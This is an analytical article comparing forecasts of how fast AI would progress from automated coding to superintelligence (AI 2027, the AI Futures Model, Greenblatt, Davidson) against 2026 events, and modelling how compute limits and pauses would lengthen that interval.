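Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated each step in two parts. They guessed how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help and without larger training runs. Then they divided by a speed-up that rises during the step. The forecast gives no simple formula, but if the speed-up grows by the same percentage with each year's worth of human research, then

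calendar time = human-only time × (1 − a ÷ b) ÷ (a × ln(b ÷ a))

where a is the speed-up at the start of the step and b is the speed-up at the end.

| Step | Human-only time | Speed-up | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |
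| Total | 118 years | | 10 months |

The published simulation also varied the inputs and had a median of about 13 months.

The estimate of a 5-fold speed-up starts from a guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast. Research as a whole would speed up far less, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and choose what to try next. The estimate of 25 comes mainly from asking AI researchers about hypothetical situations.

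The human-only times are the weakest part of the forecast. The 80% range for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, so the data hardly constrain it. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuition, which they considered unavoidable because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from. Four forecasters from the company FutureSearch, using their own intuition, gave a median of 0.55 years for the first step, compared with 0.3 in the main forecast.

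Critics paid more attention to the companion forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. The discussion of a critique by the blogger titotal focuses on the assumption about whether each doubling of AI's time horizon gets easier or harder. With median inputs, the companion model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if the doublings got easier and in September 2028 if they didn't. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* records corrections after feedback in May 2025, which made the forecast noticeably but not greatly longer. The reply to the main criticism is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. That is a good reason to expect faster growth eventually, but it doesn't show when it would begin.

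### The later AI Futures Model

A larger revision followed in December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers both the arrival of automated coding and the takeoff after it, in three stages:

1. METR's time-horizon trend, adjusted for changes in computation, labour and AI's help, gives the date of an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff.
2. The model then estimates how fast AI improves at research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, until AI can replace every researcher.
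3. After that, AI improves itself until it reaches Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which at least matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence.

Training compute grows throughout, whereas the *AI 2027* forecast held it fixed. The new model also includes experiment compute, which the earlier one ignored.

With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of the five years to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before full automation. The estimate fell partly because the new model corrected for diminishing returns, and partly because it fixed an error in how the old model interpolated speed-ups between the present and the superhuman coder. Experiment compute, updated inputs, and slower growth in computation and staff each added about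 a year.

The new model also forecasts a slower takeoff than *AI 2027* did. In *AI 2027*, each doubling of AI's speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, with better research taste as the only source of progress, each takes 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes three months, four doublings take 7.6 months at the old ratio and 16 at the new one. The ratio is very uncertain, though. Doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*.

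Lifland's version of the model gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance in less than three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and because AI companies with plenty of AI labour could choose research that needs less computation. Kokotajlo also shifted his estimate towards a faster takeoff. But he trusted the model less on takeoff than on dates, and thought disagreements about how to build such a model mattered more than the values of its inputs.

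The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal from August 2026, uses 1.5 years as the time from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI at full speed. It introduces the figure "for the sake of example" in a case about hypothetical risk assessors. People now often quote the figure as the project's forecast, but it is not the model's median. It is compatible with Lifland's probabilities, since superintelligence comes later than expert-level AI.

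### Greenblatt's forecast and a survey of academics

Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025. He took powerful AI to mean AI that could fully or almost fully automate AI research and most remote office work. He thought it would more likely than not arrive within ten years.

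Greenblatt's main reason was that existing trends were too slow. METR's data suggested that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on tasks that take people 16 hours, well short of automating research engineering. He also argued that AI can speed up engineering considerably before it speeds up overall progress much, and that advances large enough to break the trend happen perhaps once a decade. He expected that by early 2027 research engineering at leading companies would be about twice as fast, and AI would complete more than half of the engineering tasks that take a skilled person a full day.

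He worked backwards from Anthropic's prediction to make it easier to check. Engineers would have to be 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost 3 times in June and about 5 times in September. By September, AI would also have to usually complete tasks that take an engineer many months.

Academics have given much later dates, though their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Combined forecasts from the websites Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

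A late date does not imply a slow takeoff. Even a survey that asked about both milestones could mislead, because the gap between the median dates can differ from the median gap. Suppose three experts expect AI to go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing 100% over the periods 2028–2030, 2035–2050 and 2045–2047, respectively. The median start and end dates are 2035 and 2047, 12 years apart, but the median interval is two years.

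### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Start and end | Speed-up from AI | Training compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, then 100% | Calculated from AI's share of research tasks | Grows with spending and better chips | Median of 3 years |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 times | Fixed | About 1 year |
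| AI Futures Project, December 2025 (Lifland's view) | Automated Coder to superintelligence | Calculated from coding and research taste | Grows, but more slowly than in recent years | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 (example) | Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Not stated | No deliberate limit | 1.5 years |
| Redwood Research, late 2025 | Arrival of powerful AI only | About 2 times for engineering by early 2027 | Recent trends continue | None given |

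The first and fourth rows have similar endpoints, though matching top experts is harder than matching an ordinary professional. The starting points are harder to compare. If AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks a year before it automated all coding, the 1.5-year example would become 2.5 years when measured from Davidson's starting point, close to his median. If both happened at once, it would stay at 1.5 years, half his median. The one-year forecast from *AI 2027* probably starts later than Davidson's, so using his starting point would lengthen it, but using his endpoint would shorten it because the forecast runs until superintelligence. The table alone therefore doesn't show how much faster the takeoff in *AI 2027* is than Davidson's.

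### The Full Takeoff Model against events

Davidson's simulation had a median date of 2043 for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project gives 2040 for his preferred settings and reports that newer data on computation and algorithms bring the model's median forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's related GATE model gives 2034.

The difference in growth rates explains why the date moved so far. Davidson's median training requirement for AGI was 11.5 OOMs above the largest training run of the time. Closing that gap from 2023 would take until 2046 at his average rate of 0.5 OOMs a year. It would take until late 2032 at 1.2 OOMs a year, the rate that follows from annual growth of fivefold in training compute and threefold in algorithmic efficiency. Both calculations leave out any help from AI.

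The simulation also predicted the investment boom too late. It had spending speed up once AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, but training runs were already growing fivefold a year when Davidson put the share below 1%. An early boom brings AGI closer, but it can also lengthen the interval, because moving a larger share of the world's chips into one training run is a one-off gain. If developers use more of that gain before AI can readily automate 20% of tasks, less remains for afterwards, though they have used little of it so far.

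The miss therefore counts against Davidson's forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress. It provides little evidence about his gap of four orders of magnitude or his formula for automation, because AI has probably not yet reached the milestone from which he starts measuring time.

### *AI 2027* against events

The *AI 2027* forecast needs a speed-up of 5 by March 2027. METR's November assessment implies that AI was making Anthropic's models improve about 1.8 times as fast in October 2026, but the two figures measure different things. The forecast counts only algorithmic progress, while models also improve because training runs grow. At the rates above, training compute contributes 0.70 OOMs a year and algorithms contribute 0.48, a total of 1.18. If computation keeps its pace and the total becomes 1.8 times as large, then

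speed-up of algorithmic progress = (1.8 × 1.18 − 0.70) ÷ 0.48 = 3.0 times

The estimate of 3 may be too high, since it is well above the speed-up of about 1.7 that follows from Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code. To reach 5 in March, the speed-up would have to double about every seven months starting from 3, or about every three months starting from 1.7.

The blog thezvi judged METR's result to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*, while Greenblatt had found AI somewhat behind the scenario in late 2025. How well the scenario matches events depends on when one checks and what one measures. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, which is a long way from replacing a coding staff, as the scenario expects five months later. Progress has sped up roughly as the scenario expected, but AI still needs a lot of supervision.

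This result matters most for the December 2025 revision. The largest single reason for that revision's later dates was a smaller estimated speed-up from AI before it automates coding, but METR measured a large one. The correction for diminishing returns is still sound, because later discoveries can be harder to make even if AI already helps a great deal. The AI Futures Project had already moved its forecasts earlier within three months of publishing the model, and by August its staff's median dates for the Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030.

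Events have not yet tested the later speed-ups of 25, 250 and 2,000 times in the *AI 2027* forecast, because they apply to AI that can replace researchers, which nobody has built. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly nears full automation by the end of that year. If that happens, it will be the first real test of the forecast.

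### Greenblatt's forecasts against events

Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. METR's assessment implies about 1.8, with a range of 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration, so the top of his range equals the bottom of METR's. Many others were surprised too, including METR's own team.

His own formula for converting researchers' output into research speed equates a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 with researchers getting 1.3 to 1.6 times as much done, while Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic was 2.5. Most of his forecast's error therefore seems to come from underestimating how much AI would help each researcher. Limited experiment compute may still hold back progress about as much as he had forecast.

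His forecast also missed by less for the industry than for Anthropic. When METR included other developers' models, the pace was 1.4 times the earlier pace. If AI caused 80% of that increase, as METR guessed for Anthropic, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.32 times the earlier one (1 + 0.8 × 0.4), just outside his range.

His forecast for individual tasks looks better. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 13% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in March and 35% in October. At that rate they would pass 50% around March 2027, close to when he expected. METR's time horizon reached 27 hours in November, compared with the 16 hours expected from the older trend by the end of the year, although METR had changed its tasks. At the current doubling time, that is about three months ahead of the older trend.

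His doubts about powerful AI arriving by early 2027 have held up so far. He chose to judge Anthropic's prediction at the start of July 2027, so it could still come true. But by his own timeline, AI should usually have been able to complete engineering tasks that take many months by September, and in October OpenAI's agents failed at most tasks that take a working day. Even if his doubts prove correct, he could be wrong about the speed-up, because a forecaster can underestimate how useful AI is today and still be right that full automation is further off.

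### Deliberate slowing as an input

All of these intervals assume that nobody deliberately slows down, which has become a less safe assumption. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. But full speed remains the default so far. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September, provides for safety audits but does not limit the pace of development.

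In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models the effects of a limit. The model takes the interval from the 18-month example as an assumption, so its results show how a slowdown would lengthen that interval but aren't evidence for the 18 months. It also assumes that computation doubles every six months and that an AI company at full speed uses half of it to make its AI models more capable.

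Suppose the company cuts that share from 50% to 25%. Research speed depends on the square root of research compute, so the pace falls to 71% of what it was, as Gan (2026) explains in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. If the company had the same total computation at each level of ability as before, the interval would grow from 18 months to 25.5. But chips keep accumulating during the extra months, so the company reaches each level with more of them:

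2^(T ÷ 12) = 1 + √(50% ÷ 25%) × (2^(18 ÷ 12) − 1)

This gives T = 22.1 months. Halving the research compute adds only about four months. To add a full year, the company would have to cut research to 7.7% of its compute.

Chips have a larger effect after a complete pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives equations for a company that stops its research and later resumes, devoting the same share of its computation to research as before. If the company pauses for the first 12 months, it resumes with four times as much computation and needs 11.2 more months instead of 18. The whole interval then lasts about 23 months, so the year's pause delays the end by about five months. A limit fixed as a percentage of computation loosens in the same way. After a year, an eighth of the company's computation can do as much research as half of it did at the start.

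In this model, chips double every six months whatever the rules are. A company that could not sell better models might earn less and order fewer chips, in which case a pause would delay the end by more. But the AI Futures Project warns that if an international agreement left a lot of computation unused, takeoff could be very fast once the agreement broke down. Chips also help anyone who secretly breaks such an agreement. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a rival six months behind a paused leader would need 12 months to catch up if it began at the start of a joint pause, but only 8.6 months if it began after one year and 5.7 if it began after two.

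Different limits lengthen different parts of the interval. The AI Futures Project expects a fixed share of computation to cause most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak. A rule that researchers may use only models at least nine months old would slow the later stages more, because a nine-month-old model is furthest behind when progress is fastest. A forecaster should therefore state the interval at full speed, the interval under a particular limit, and the probability of that limit. Averaging 18 months at full speed with 23 months with a pause would hide that, in the second case, AI makes no progress for a year and then makes all of it in less than a year.
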